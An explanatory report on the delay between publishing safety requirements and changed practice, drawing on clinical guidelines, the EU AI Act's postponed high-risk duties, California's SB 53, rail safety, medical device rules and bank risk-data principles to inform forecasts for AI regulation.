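# How long safety requirements take to change practice in large organisations, and what this implies for AI

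## The four dates between a published requirement and changed practice

A safety requirement is a rule, standard or formal commitment that obliges an organisation to do something to reduce harm. Hospitals have them for infection control, banks for the data they use to measure risk, shops for storing card numbers, and government departments for patching software. The companies that build the most capable AI models have had some since September 2023, at first in documents they wrote for themselves.

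A published requirement changes practice only after people read it, pay for the work, alter the systems and retrain the staff. In a large organisation that can take years, and the paperwork can look complete even when the work hasn't been done. The time older rules took to change practice can help us estimate when a new AI rule will start to lower risk, but that time depends, more than one might expect, on which start and end dates we choose.

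### Four dates, three lags

Publication is the day the final text becomes public. The application date is the day the requirement becomes legally binding, which may differ from the day a law enters into force. Assessed compliance comes when a named assessor, such as a regulator or an auditor, finds that the organisation meets the requirement on a stated test. Changed practice is a lasting difference in what staff and systems do. It counts only if someone has observed it, because an organisation's own report that it has changed is weak evidence.

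```
harm known      publication     application       assessed          changed
                                date              compliance        practice
|               |               |                 |                 |
|-earlier delay-|---legal lag---|-compliance lag--|
                |-------------------practice lag--------------------|
```

The legal lag runs from publication to the application date, and the compliance lag runs from the application date to assessed compliance. The practice lag runs from publication to changed practice, so it overlaps the other two and is not their sum. A voluntary commitment has no application date, so its compliance lag starts on the day by which the signatories were expected to act.

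Real cases do not always follow the order in the drawing. A firm may change how it works long before any assessor arrives. It may also pass its assessment through paper compliance, where it has the right documents and job titles but the work has not changed.

A different delay occurs before publication, between the day people learn of a harm or a remedy and the day someone writes a rule about it. Experts took 13 years after the first successful trials to recommend clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks. Hospitals had no recommendation to follow in those years, so the delay lay with the people who write recommendations. Shortening it requires different measures from getting hospitals to follow a published recommendation sooner.

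Some of the four dates are easier to establish than others for California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The legal lag was therefore 94 days, or nearly four times that if counted from the bill's introduction on 7 January 2025. Compliance is harder to date. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), provides for yearly official reports from January 2027 on safety incidents and whistleblower disclosures, but these reports will not establish whether a given company has complied. In November 2026, ten months after the Act took effect, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) was still discussing the choices California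 faced in implementing it. Some of the practice also came before the law, as the Legislature stated in the Act itself that the major developers had already made it an industry practice to write and publish safety frameworks.

### Who issues requirements, and how far they bind

AI requirements apply to two kinds of organisation, deployers and developers. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work, as a hospital does with a diagnostic tool or a bank with a credit model. The EU's AI Act defines a deployer similarly in the European Commission's *Article 3*, as a body "using an AI system under its authority", excluding personal use. A developer builds and releases AI models. The Act's nearest term, "provider", is broader because it also covers a firm that has others build a system and then sells it under its own name.

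A frontier safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for testing its most capable models and acting on the results. It typically names a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the developer must have in place once a model comes close to having it. An evaluation regime is a standing arrangement that sets who tests AI systems, what they test for, when they test, and what happens as a result. It can be part of a framework or imposed by law.

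Legislators issue the most binding requirements, backed by penalties. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the frontier AI laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois. These laws can be narrow in scope. California's SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

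Regulators issue both regulations and guidance, which look alike but differ in legal force. A regulation made under a statute is as binding as the statute itself, while guidance is not binding. For example, Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the EU guidelines on what counts as an AI system are "not legally binding". In practice the difference can be smaller, because a firm that ignores guidance may later have to explain itself to the body that wrote it.

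Standards bodies write technical specifications but cannot compel anyone to follow them. The specifications gain force when a law, a regulator or a contract refers to them. SB 53 gives them only weak force, because it requires a large developer to describe how its framework incorporates national and international standards but leaves open how much of them to incorporate.

Firms also make voluntary commitments. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, and four more joined later. The evaluation group METR counted twelve companies that had published one by December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) accurately describes the contents of these documents as tests and mitigations that developers "intend to implement". The Australian Department of Industry's *Second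 key update* (2025), a summary of the same findings, adds that implementation "can be mixed".

SB 53 makes this last kind of text legally binding. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and it must not make materially false statements about its compliance. But the developer still chooses most of what the framework contains, and it may revise the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Who writes the framework therefore matters as well as whether it is binding, because a company that writes down what it already does has a compliance lag of zero without making anyone safer.

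### Seventeen years, from when to when?

Medicine has an older literature on lags than AI governance does, and one widely repeated figure from it is that research takes 17 years to reach practice. The usual source is a 2000 review by Balas and Boren, *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement*. PubMed, the medical literature database, listed 2,237 citations of it by April 2025. In *Does the “17-year gap” tell the right story about implementation science?*, Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025) examined 135 recent papers that cite the review. Of these, 77 repeated the 17-year figure and another 28 cited the review to show that implementation is too slow.

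What Balas and Boren did was fairly simple. They took nine procedures, among them flu vaccination, mammography and eye examinations for diabetics. For each they found the landmark trial and the current rate of use, and divided the rate by the years between. The average came to 3.2 percentage points a year. Starting from zero, then, half of eligible patients would be receiving a procedure after

50 ÷ 3.2 = 15.6 years.

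Earlier studies had suggested that evidence takes at least 6.3 years to reach reviews and textbooks, which left 9.3 years for the move from textbook to clinic. Submission, publication and indexing take up the remaining 1.4 years or so of the 17.

Adoption rates varied widely around the average. Going by the dates of the sources in their table, cholesterol screening gained almost six percentage points a year and would have reached half of patients in under nine years, while clot-dissolving drugs gained about one point a year and would have needed about 45 years. The assumption that adoption grows at a steady rate is also doubtful. Mammography use in the United States took 16 years from the first trial to reach 30 percent and only five more to pass 50 percent.

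Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, took the figure apart more thoroughly. They collected 23 papers that measured delays in health research and wrote down where each clock started and stopped. Some of what they found:

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Original research | Use in practice | 17 |
| Oldest paper in a chain of citations on newborn care | Most recent paper in the chain | 13 to 21 |
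| Discovery of a drug | Sale of the drug | 10 to 17 |
| Publication of a heart-attack trial | Expert recommendation | 6 to 13 |
| Publication of research | UK clinical guideline | 0 to 49, median 8 |
| Start of clinical testing | US marketing approval | 7.5 |
| First description of a treatment | Highly cited paper | median 24 |

The figure of 17 years appears in each of the top three rows, but the rows cover different intervals. Only the interval in the top row ends with a patient receiving the treatment. Its 17 years is the sum of estimates from separate studies of separate stages, using the low end of a 6-to-13-year estimate for one stage. Using the whole range, Morris and colleagues got 17 to 23 years. They suspected that the agreement on 17 might partly reflect the difficulty of tracing anything further back, because citation indexes only go back so far and people forget.

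One could conclude that the number is worthless. That goes a little too far, because a later study with a cleaner design landed nearby. Khan, Chambers and Neta (2021), in *Revisiting time to translation*, followed five cancer-control practices in the United States from landmark study to first guideline to 50 percent use, and they averaged 15 years. Staff of the National Cancer Institute still use that figure, most recently Villalobos, Damonte and Chambers (2026), in *The Evidence-Based Cancer Control Programs website*. More useful than the average is the split, here worked out from the dates that Khan and colleagues give:

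| Practice | Study to guideline | Guideline to 50% use | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography | 9 | 12 | 21 |
| Doctors' advice to quit smoking | 17 | −4 | 13 |
| Colorectal cancer screening | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| HPV co-testing for cervical cancer | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| HPV vaccination | 4 | 10 | 14 |

The middle column is roughly the practice lag, if practice counts as changed once it reaches half of eligible patients. It averages just under eight years. The other half of the well-known 15- or 17-year delay passed before any guideline existed, so a forecaster who applied the full delay to an existing rule would count the rule-writing time twice. The minus four is correct because more than half of smokers who saw a doctor were already getting the advice in 1992, four years before the first guideline came out in 1996.

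Even here the measured lag depends heavily on the choice of dates. For mammography, Khan and colleagues count from 1971, when a large New York trial was first reported, while Balas and Boren count from a later report of the same trial, in 1982. Use passed 50 percent in 1992, so the lag is 21 years or ten, depending on which report one thinks should have persuaded people. The end date also depends on which group is measured. Non-Hispanic white Americans reached 50 percent for colorectal screening in 2005, Black Americans in 2008 and Hispanic Americans in 2018. Balas and Boren themselves asked whether 50 percent was an acceptable threshold for success, and it plainly would not be for most safety rules, such as a requirement that a bank encrypt its customer records.

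Later researchers have tried to clarify the definitions. Proctor and colleagues, whose work *Enhancing Impact* cites, define the speed of implementation as the time from when a recommendation, such as a guideline, is ready to act on until the practice is identifiably in use. This is nearly the same as the practice lag. According to *Re-conceptualizing implementation outcomes of health innovations as modes or attributes*, they also time its stages separately, measuring how long an organisation takes to adopt the new practice, to train people to do it properly, and to spread it across the organisation.

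None of these medical figures transfers directly to AI. A clinical guideline advises thousands of separate doctors, whose patients may refuse what it recommends, while a safety law requires a named company to act by a set date. The law should therefore change practice faster, though it also gives the company a reason to appear compliant before its practice has changed.

### The lag a forecaster needs

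Legal lags are easy to find because the dates are in the statute. Compliance lags are harder to find, but supervisors and auditors often publish them. The practice lag is the hardest to measure, because someone has to observe the work and studies often end before practice has changed. It is still the lag to forecast, because a safety rule reduces risk only once people follow it in their work.

A British study that Morris and colleagues cite estimated how much this kind of delay reduces the yearly return on heart-disease research, counting only the health gains. The return was 9 percent with a lag of 17 years between research and benefit, 13 percent with a lag of ten years, and 6 percent with a lag of 25. Some delay is still worthwhile when the time is spent checking that a treatment is safe.

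Suppose a safety rule would prevent ten serious injuries a year at one company. The rule applies three months after publication, and the company passes its audit a year later, but work on the floor doesn't change until the end of the fifth year after publication. The company is officially compliant after 15 months, but about fifty injuries that the rule was written to prevent happen before the work changes.

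## From publication to legal force, and why the date moves

The company in that example had three months between publication and the application date. Large European regulations often allow two years or more. A forecast has to estimate the legal lag even though the law states the application date, because legislators can change that date. In July 2026 the EU changed it for the most demanding part of its AI Act, and the change took effect six days before the duties would have started to bind.

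### In force, applicable, enforceable

A European regulation has several starting dates. Entry into force, usually 20 days after publication, makes the text part of the law and lets public bodies begin preparing for it. Firms don't have to do anything until the application date, which is when the legal lag ends. Some duties also have a transition period, which gives existing products or organisations extra time. The power to impose fines may start later still.

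The EU published the AI Act on 12 July 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August. Under the original timetable in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, the Act's bans on practices such as social scoring applied from 2 February 2025, but its chapter on penalties applied only from 2 August 2025. For those six months, a company that broke one of the bans was acting illegally but could not be fined under the Act. For developers of general-purpose models, fines became possible a full year after their duties began. Most of the Act's other rules applied from 2 August 2026. The Commission and national authorities began enforcement that day, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

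### Sixteen more months

The Act's heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring, education and policing, or because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device. Providers of these systems must manage their risks, check the training data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Organisations that use the systems also have duties. The 2024 text set these duties to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses and 2 August 2027 for products.

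On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed a postponement in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). The duties would start some months after the Commission confirmed that the necessary technical standards were available, with latest possible dates as backstops. A floating date follows actual readiness more closely, but it leaves firms unable to plan. On 7 May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to turn the backstops into fixed start dates. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June.

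The result, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), was published on 24 July. Under the usual 20-day wait, it would have entered into force on 13 August, eleven days after the duties it was meant to postpone began to apply. The legislators therefore had it enter into force on the third day after publication, 27 July. A firm preparing in the spring of 2026 had to work towards the old date while expecting the new one.

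The legal lag, counted from publication of the Act on 12 July 2024, changed as follows:

```
Listed uses (hiring, credit, policing ...)
   old date   2 August 2026        751 days
   new date   2 December 2027    1,238 days    (+65%)

AI in regulated products
   old date   2 August 2027      1,116 days
   new date   2 August 2028      1,482 days    (+33%)
```

California's SB 53, with its much shorter lag, did not depend on technical standards that no one had yet finished.

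Much of the Act kept its dates. The law firm Cooley lists the duties that moved and those that did not, and the amended text confirms most of the list:

| Duty | Date in the 2024 Act | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | 2 February 2025 | same |
| AI literacy of staff | 2 February 2025 | same, but weaker |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | same |
| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot; labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | same |
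| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, new systems | 2 August 2026 | same |
| The same marks, systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems, listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| A national test environment ("sandbox") in each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

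The AI literacy duty changed while its start date stayed the same. From February 2025, providers and deployers had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They must now take measures to support it, and Lewis Silkin (2026) points out that the law no longer requires any specific outcome. Any estimate of how long compliance took that starts from February 2025 therefore covers two different requirements.

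The amendment also added a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applied from 2 December 2026, 131 days after publication. In the same document, legislators gave another requirement more than three years.

### Duties without a yardstick

The high-risk duties needed longer partly because the Act states them in general terms. A system must have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, and its data must be "sufficiently representative". A bank that scores loan applicants cannot tell from these words how many wrong refusals are too many, or how to test for them. The legislators left such questions to harmonised standards, technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request.

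Once the Commission has cited a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system built to that standard meets the legal duties it covers. This is called a presumption of conformity. Without such a standard, a firm has to interpret the law itself and hope that the authority in each country where it sells will agree.

In May 2023, before the Act was final, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver the AI standards by April 2025, but they missed that deadline. The Commission revised its request in June 2025, though sources differ on the new deadline. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives August 2025, while the standards committee's own presentation, in the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), gives August 2026. The committee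 had finished no standards by August 2025 and one by August 2026.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up work on the standards. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, with the aim of having the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The two bodies also allowed drafts to skip a formal vote. The law firm CMS reported that several members of the technical committee had warned that these shortcuts could undermine consensus. The full committee met in Copenhagen from 18 to 21 November, where the Commission pressed for the "long-overdue standards", according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*. On the second day, the Commission published its proposal to postpone the duties.

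A finished standard has no legal effect at first. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews the text against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. CEN and CENELEC adopted the first AI standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. A firm trying to comply by the old deadline of 2 August would therefore have had only one newly published standard, which did not yet carry the presumption of conformity. That standard would also have been of limited help with the hardest questions, such as how accurate a credit model must be, because it covers the provider's quality management.

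The other standards are further behind. In July 2026, drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were still out for public comment, and two more, on bias and data quality, had not reached that stage, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026). DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists 11 November as the end of the German comment period on risk management. EN 18286 took a little under a year from the start of public comment to legal effect. At that pace, the risk-management standard would take legal effect around the middle of 2027, give or take a few months, and firms would have perhaps half a year to apply it before December. Finishing the standards will therefore probably take up most of the 16 extra months.

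What the law requires depends largely on these texts, so it matters who writes them and whether outsiders can see the work. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about the development of EU standards for AI (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Was the postponement justified?

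The legislators argued partly from cost. If firms had to comply before the standards existed, many would guess at the requirements and later have to rebuild. The recitals, which set out the reasons for the amendment, also mention delays in setting up national authorities and the bodies that certify products. The lack of both standards and certifiers would have made compliance difficult for some systems. For example, a provider of a biometric system may assess the system itself if it follows harmonised standards. Where none exist, it must use an outside body, and member states had been slow to designate any.

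That argument is good for the technical duties but weaker for the rest, because the amendment moved the high-risk duties as a block, including some that need no standard. An employer does not need a technical specification to tell its workers that a high-risk AI system will be used on them, yet this duty also moved to December 2027. The Act also lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" when standards fail to arrive, but by the summer of 2026 it had not supplied any.

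Critics of postponement also make the broader argument that delay rewards firms that didn't prepare. Suppose two firms sell hiring software. One spends 2025 and early 2026 hiring compliance staff, documenting its data and redesigning its product, while the other waits. If the deadline is then postponed by 16 months, the first firm has paid for compliance earlier than it needed to, and both firms have less reason to prepare early for the next deadline. Job applicants also go without the protection for those 16 months.

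How far this applies to the AI Act depends on who was late. The standards bodies and national governments were late, and a firm could hardly have prepared fully for tests that did not exist. Firms that did the general work early, such as listing their AI systems and documenting their data, will still need most of it in 2027. But firms do have an incentive to wait. European banks welcomed the delay (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*), and Cooley and Lewis Silkin both told clients not to relax, which suggests that some were tempted to.

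### Systems already on the market

New requirements often apply only to products that reach the market after the application date. Under the amended Article 111 of the Act, a high-risk system that reached the market before its application date is exempt from the new duties indefinitely, unless its design changes significantly. The exemption covers a type and model rather than individual units, so a vendor that sells a single copy of a CV-screening tool in November 2027 may still sell identical copies in 2030 without meeting the high-risk requirements.

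In the 2024 text the cut-off was 2 August 2026. It is now the date the duties start to apply, so the postponement has also enlarged the exempt group. Every hiring or credit system that vendors launch in the 16 additional months will be exempt unless they change its design. For AI in regulated products, the cut-off has moved by two years, from August 2026 to August 2028, although the duties were postponed by only one year.

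Much therefore depends on what counts as a significant change. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the test as whether someone has "substantially modified" the system, and the 2024 Act treats the two expressions as equivalent in substance. But the Act defines a substantial modification partly as a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment, and an exempt system has never had such an assessment. Vendors update AI products far more often than products such as lifts, so many may lose the exemption quickly. A vendor might also hold back an improvement, perhaps even one that would make the system safer, to keep the exemption.

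The rules are stricter for high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities. Providers and deployers of these systems must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the systems don't change. The pre-amendment summary *EU AI Act* shows that this deadline was already in the original Act, although Cooley presents it as new. The ban on sexual images made without consent has no exemption for existing systems.

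### Trains and medical devices

Other legislators have moved safety deadlines by much more than 16 months. In September 2008 a commuter train in Chatsworth, California, ran a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The Rail Safety Improvement Act became law within five weeks, on 16 October 2008. It required railroads to install positive train control by 31 December 2015 on lines that carry passengers or certain toxic chemicals. The system tracks each train and brakes it automatically if the driver is about to pass a stop signal or take a curve too fast.

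Seven years was too short. Railroads had to develop equipment that would work on one another's tracks, obtain radio spectrum and put up thousands of antenna poles. Federal regulators delayed the poles for about a year while they decided how to review their effect on historic and tribal sites. By the autumn of 2015 most railroads expected to miss the deadline, and several warned that they would stop carrying passengers and toxic chemicals on 1 January 2016 rather than break the law. On 29 October 2015 Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railroads that met certain conditions. The Federal Railroad Administration announced on 29 December 2020 that the system was working on all 57,536 miles of track where it was required.

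This case supports the critics in one respect. When nearly all the regulated firms miss a deadline, a legislature cannot easily punish them, because doing so would stop the trains. The case also shows that postponing a safety requirement can lead to deaths. In December 2017, two years after the original deadline, an Amtrak train entered a 30 mph curve at about 80 mph near DuPont, Washington, and derailed, killing three people. Positive train control was not yet working on that line, and federal investigators found that it would have prevented the accident.

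The EU's Medical Device Regulation, published on 5 May 2017, is closer to the AI Act in design. It followed a scandal over breast implants that a French company had filled with industrial silicone. It requires stronger clinical evidence, which designated private firms called notified bodies must check for all but the simplest devices. The regulation was due to apply on 26 May 2020, but in April 2020, with hospitals and manufacturers occupied by the pandemic, the EU postponed it by a year.

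Devices with certificates under the older rules had a separate transition period, until May 2024, but the notified bodies lacked the capacity to certify them all in time. By October 2022 manufacturers had filed roughly 8,000 applications and the notified bodies had issued fewer than 2,000 certificates. Hospitals risked losing devices they used every day, so in March 2023 the EU extended the transition to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for the others.

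| Requirement | Original lag in years | Lag after the moves | Time left when the first move became law |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, listed high-risk uses | 2.1 | 3.4 | 6 days |
| Medical devices, new | 3.1 | 4.1 | 32 days |
| Medical devices, older certificates | 7.1 | up to 11.7 | 14 months |
| Positive train control | 7.2 | up to 12.2 | 63 days |

These are all cases in which the date moved, so they can't be used to estimate how often dates move. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, applied on the date first set. But in three of the four rows, the change came within about two months of the deadline, so a date can look firm for years and still change near the end.

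Unlike the AI Act's extension, the railroad and medical device extensions came with conditions. To get time beyond 2018, a railroad had to have installed all its equipment and acquired its spectrum by the end of that year. A device manufacturer could use the longer transition only if it had applied to a notified body by 26 May 2024 and signed an agreement with one by 26 September. A firm that had done nothing did not get the extra time, so the conditions gave firms a reason to start. The AI Act's new dates apply to every provider of a high-risk system, whether or not it has begun to prepare.

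## From legal force to full compliance

Legislators set the date when the compliance lag starts, but its end depends on who assesses the organisation and how much they demand. Two assessors could look at the same bank in the same week and disagree about whether its lag was over.

Banking has the best-documented case. Between 2016 and 2022, supervisors graded the world's largest banks four times against the same set of principles on risk data, and an international committee published the totals. Most of the banks had until January 2016 to comply, but at the last assessment, in June 2022, two of 31 complied fully.

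### What the principles require

In the financial crisis that began in 2007, many large banks could not add up their own risks. Suppose a big corporate borrower looked likely to fail, and a bank's directors wanted to know how much the bank could lose. The Paris branch might have lent the company money, the London subsidiary sold it derivatives, and the New York office promised it a credit line. Each office might have recorded the company under a slightly different name in a separate computer system. If staff took two weeks to find, match and add up these entries, the directors had to make decisions without the total.

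The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a body of central bankers and supervisors that writes standards for banks, responded in January 2013 with *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting*. Bankers call it BCBS 239, after its number in the Committee's series. It contains 14 principles, eleven for banks and three for supervisors. Of the eleven for banks, the first two cover the foundations, board oversight and sound data and IT systems. The next four cover gathering data, which should be accurate, complete, timely and adaptable to unusual requests. The last five cover the reports that managers receive, including their accuracy, how often they arrive and who gets them.

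The Committee expected banks to meet all the principles at the same time. It set no maximum number of hours for producing a report and no maximum error rate. The principles therefore left much to the assessor's judgement, as does the "appropriate level" of accuracy required by the EU's AI Act. Unlike for the Act, no technical standard was being prepared to make the requirements more specific.

The January 2016 deadline covered banks that the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, had designated as "global systemically important" in 2011 or 2012. These are banks so large and connected that the failure of one could damage the whole system. Banks added to the list later had three years from their designation. The Board had proposed the beginning of 2016 in November 2011, 14 months before the principles came out, noting that extra capital requirements for the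 same banks would start to apply then. The deadline therefore seems to have followed the timetable for the capital requirements. When the Committee explained the date, it did not mention any estimate of how long it would take to rebuild a global bank's data systems.

The Committee did foresee the risk that banks might give the work less priority "as the memories of the crisis fade over time", because it needed a lot of money and staff and might pay off only in the long run.

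The Committee cannot make law, so its principles bind a bank only where a national authority adopts them. A footnote in its latest progress report explains that it used the word "compliance" for every bank, although some jurisdictions had never made the principles part of their national rules. In those jurisdictions, January 2016 was the date by which banks were expected to comply, not the date a rule took effect, and a bank with a low rating had not necessarily broken any rule. The Committee publishes only anonymous totals that do not separate the two groups, so they cannot show whether banks complied sooner where the principles were binding.

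### One, three, none, two

In its first three progress reports, the Committee relied on banks' assessments of themselves. From the fourth report on, the Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2017), it used ratings by the supervisors responsible for each bank. In the later assessments, supervisors gave each bank a rating from 1 to 4 on each principle:

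| Rating | Meaning | Work still needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Fully compliant | None; existing systems achieve the principle's aim |
| 3 | Largely compliant | Minor |
| 2 | Materially non-compliant | Significant |
| 1 | Not adopted | All of it |

A bank complied fully only if it scored 4 on every principle. Few did:

| Date of the ratings | Published | Banks assessed | Fully compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
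| January 2016 deadline | March 2017 | 30 | 1 |
| 2017 | June 2018 | 30 | 3 |
| End of 2018 | April 2020 | 34 | 0 |
| June 2022 | November 2023 | 31 | 2 |

At most six different banks ever held the top rating on every principle, and that assumes no bank appears twice in the last column. Well over half of the original 30 therefore went without it in every assessment up to June 2022, nearly six and a half years after the deadline. The typical bank took longer than that, but nobody can yet say how much longer. Statisticians call such data censored, meaning that observation ended before the event happened. Averaging the lags of only the few banks that did comply would give a figure of a year or two, which is far too low for the typical bank.

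The low counts come partly from the arithmetic of a test with eleven parts. Suppose a bank had an 80 percent chance of the top rating on each principle, and that the chances were independent. Its chance of full compliance would be

0.8¹¹ ≈ 0.086,

or fewer than three banks in a group of 31. Real ratings aren't independent, because weak IT systems pull down several of them at once. Still, a count of two is compatible with good marks on most of the individual principles. It could also hide bad ones, so the count needs to be read alongside the ratings.

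### Why the count fell to zero

The Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2020) reports higher average ratings than in 2017 on every principle, even though the number of fully compliant banks had fallen from three to none. No bank received the lowest rating on any principle. Over the next three and a half years, the number of fully compliant banks rose to two, but average ratings slipped for governance, timeliness and the accuracy of reports, and one bank fell to the lowest rating on governance.

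The Committee partly attributed the lost top ratings to two changes. Banks had become more aware of the problem and had analysed their data in more depth. They had also widened their projects beyond risk management to areas such as financial reporting and plans for winding the bank up in a crisis. For example, a bank that earned a 4 in 2017 for the data behind its credit-risk reports might later have added its accounts to the project and found that the two sets of figures did not match. It could then lose the 4 even though its systems had got no worse.

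As supervisors gained experience, they also used more detailed methods, and some refined what they expected of banks. They hired outside firms to check progress and ran "fire drills", in which a bank has to produce an unusual report at short notice. A fire drill is a harder test than a review of policies and plans because it shows whether the bank can produce the figures.

Closer inspection may also explain some of the lower ratings in 2022, according to the Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023). Supervisors in some countries had used on-site inspections more. The pandemic and other shocks had exposed further weaknesses, because managers wanted figures more often and in forms the systems had not produced before.

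The published totals do not show what happened to the three banks rated compliant in 2017. If their data got worse, they complied and then lapsed. If supervisors only examined the banks more closely, the banks had never met the standard as supervisors later understood it, and their compliance lag did not end in 2017. Average ratings rose, which suggests that closer scrutiny, or the wider scope of the projects, mattered more than worsening data.

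### Fully or largely?

At the end of 2018 no bank complied fully with all the principles. But supervisors rated only nine banks as materially non-compliant with the principle on data architecture and IT, which the Committee singled out as a continuing challenge for many banks. The rest, about three-quarters of the banks, were rated 3 (largely compliant) or 4 (fully compliant) on that principle. By June 2022 most banks were rated 3 or 4 across the principles.

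The choice of test therefore changes the lag by years. For the typical bank, the lag from the deadline to "largely compliant" on data architecture was at most about three years. The lag to "fully compliant" on all the principles was more than six years, and may not have ended. People can cite the same banks to show that the principles failed, by quoting "two of 31", or that they mostly worked, by quoting the 3s and 4s.

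There is a good case for the looser test. By definition, a bank with a 3 has only minor work left, and most of the benefit should arrive before the last minor fault is fixed. Full compliance also has to be maintained. A bank that merges with a competitor or launches a new product has to bring the new data up to standard, and the Committee itself describes implementation as an ongoing process.

But the looser test relies on supervisors judging correctly what counts as minor. More banks were materially non-compliant with several principles in 2022 than in 2019, perhaps partly because the earlier ratings, given before the pandemic, had missed faults that appeared only under stress. Banks need good risk data most in a crisis, so a rating that holds only in quiet years is less useful than it seems. The date when organisations become "largely compliant" is probably more useful than the date of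 full compliance for forecasting when a rule starts to reduce risk, provided that the assessor has tested their systems under pressure. Neither date is enough to forecast when a regulator can stop monitoring them.

### What the banks expected

Banks have predicted their own compliance dates at least twice. In the Committee's progress report of January 2015, a year before the deadline, 14 of 31 banks said they would not fully comply in time, and the other 17 presumably expected to. Supervisors later rated the banks and found that one had fully complied in time.

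The second set of predictions is more detailed. During the 2019 assessment, supervisors recorded when each bank was expected to reach full compliance:

| Expected by the end of | Banks | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 10 | 10 |
| 2020 | 13 | 23 |
| 2021 | 6 | 29 |
| Later | 5 | 34 |

By the end of 2021, 29 of 34 banks, or 85 percent, should have complied fully. Six months later, two of 31 banks, or 6 percent, had done so.

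The comparison is a little unfair to the banks. The two groups were not identical, because banks join and leave the list, and a bank could in principle have complied in 2020 and slipped back by 2022. Supervisors were also raising their expectations while the banks worked. The pandemic began midway through the forecast period, although the first ten banks were supposed to have finished before then.

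The Committee's wording also leaves some doubt about what the banks had predicted. The table gives dates for "full compliance", but according to the text beside it, most banks expected to implement the principles "fully or in large part" by the end of 2020. Judged against full compliance, the forecasts were almost completely wrong. But if some banks meant "in large part", their forecasts were much more accurate, since most ratings in 2022 were 3 or 4.

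Even so, these allowances can't account for the whole gap between 85 percent and 6 percent on full compliance. The Committee's explanation in 2023 was that banks' programmes had often lacked money and board attention, and that several banks had underestimated how far their projects depended on one another and on legacy systems. Banks probably also chose optimistic dates, because a bank that told its supervisor in 2019 that it would comply in 2025 would have invited awkward questions.

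The Basel Committee (2018) had already reported that most of the 30 banks made "at best, marginal progress" during 2017 and that many had postponed their expected compliance dates. A forecaster who knew this in 2019 should have treated the new dates as the earliest plausible ones. That would have been a better guide than the banks' own plans, but it would not have produced an estimate of when they would comply.

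### Ten years after the deadline

The June 2022 count of two is still the latest. In January 2026, ten years after the deadline, the Committee published a newsletter on the principles with no new ratings. According to the Basel Committee's *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026), achieving the intended results "remains a continuous effort". Banks still had trouble with data lineage, which means tracing a figure in a report back to where it was first recorded. Some still struggled to produce accurate reports at short notice, which many banks had failed to do in the financial crisis.

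The Committee found in 2023 that AI had not yet materially changed how banks assemble risk data, and in the 2026 newsletter it described adoption as still at an early stage. AI tools need good data, which many banks lack.

More recent judgements come from the European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area. They cover over a hundred banks, most smaller than those on the Basel Committee's list, so one can't simply add them to the earlier series. In its priorities for 2025–27, the ECB (2024) noted that some banks "have still not addressed major shortcomings" in risk data despite years of contact with supervisors. That December its board approved a strategy to check every supervised bank, first on whether directors took responsibility for the problem, then on data quality and IT.

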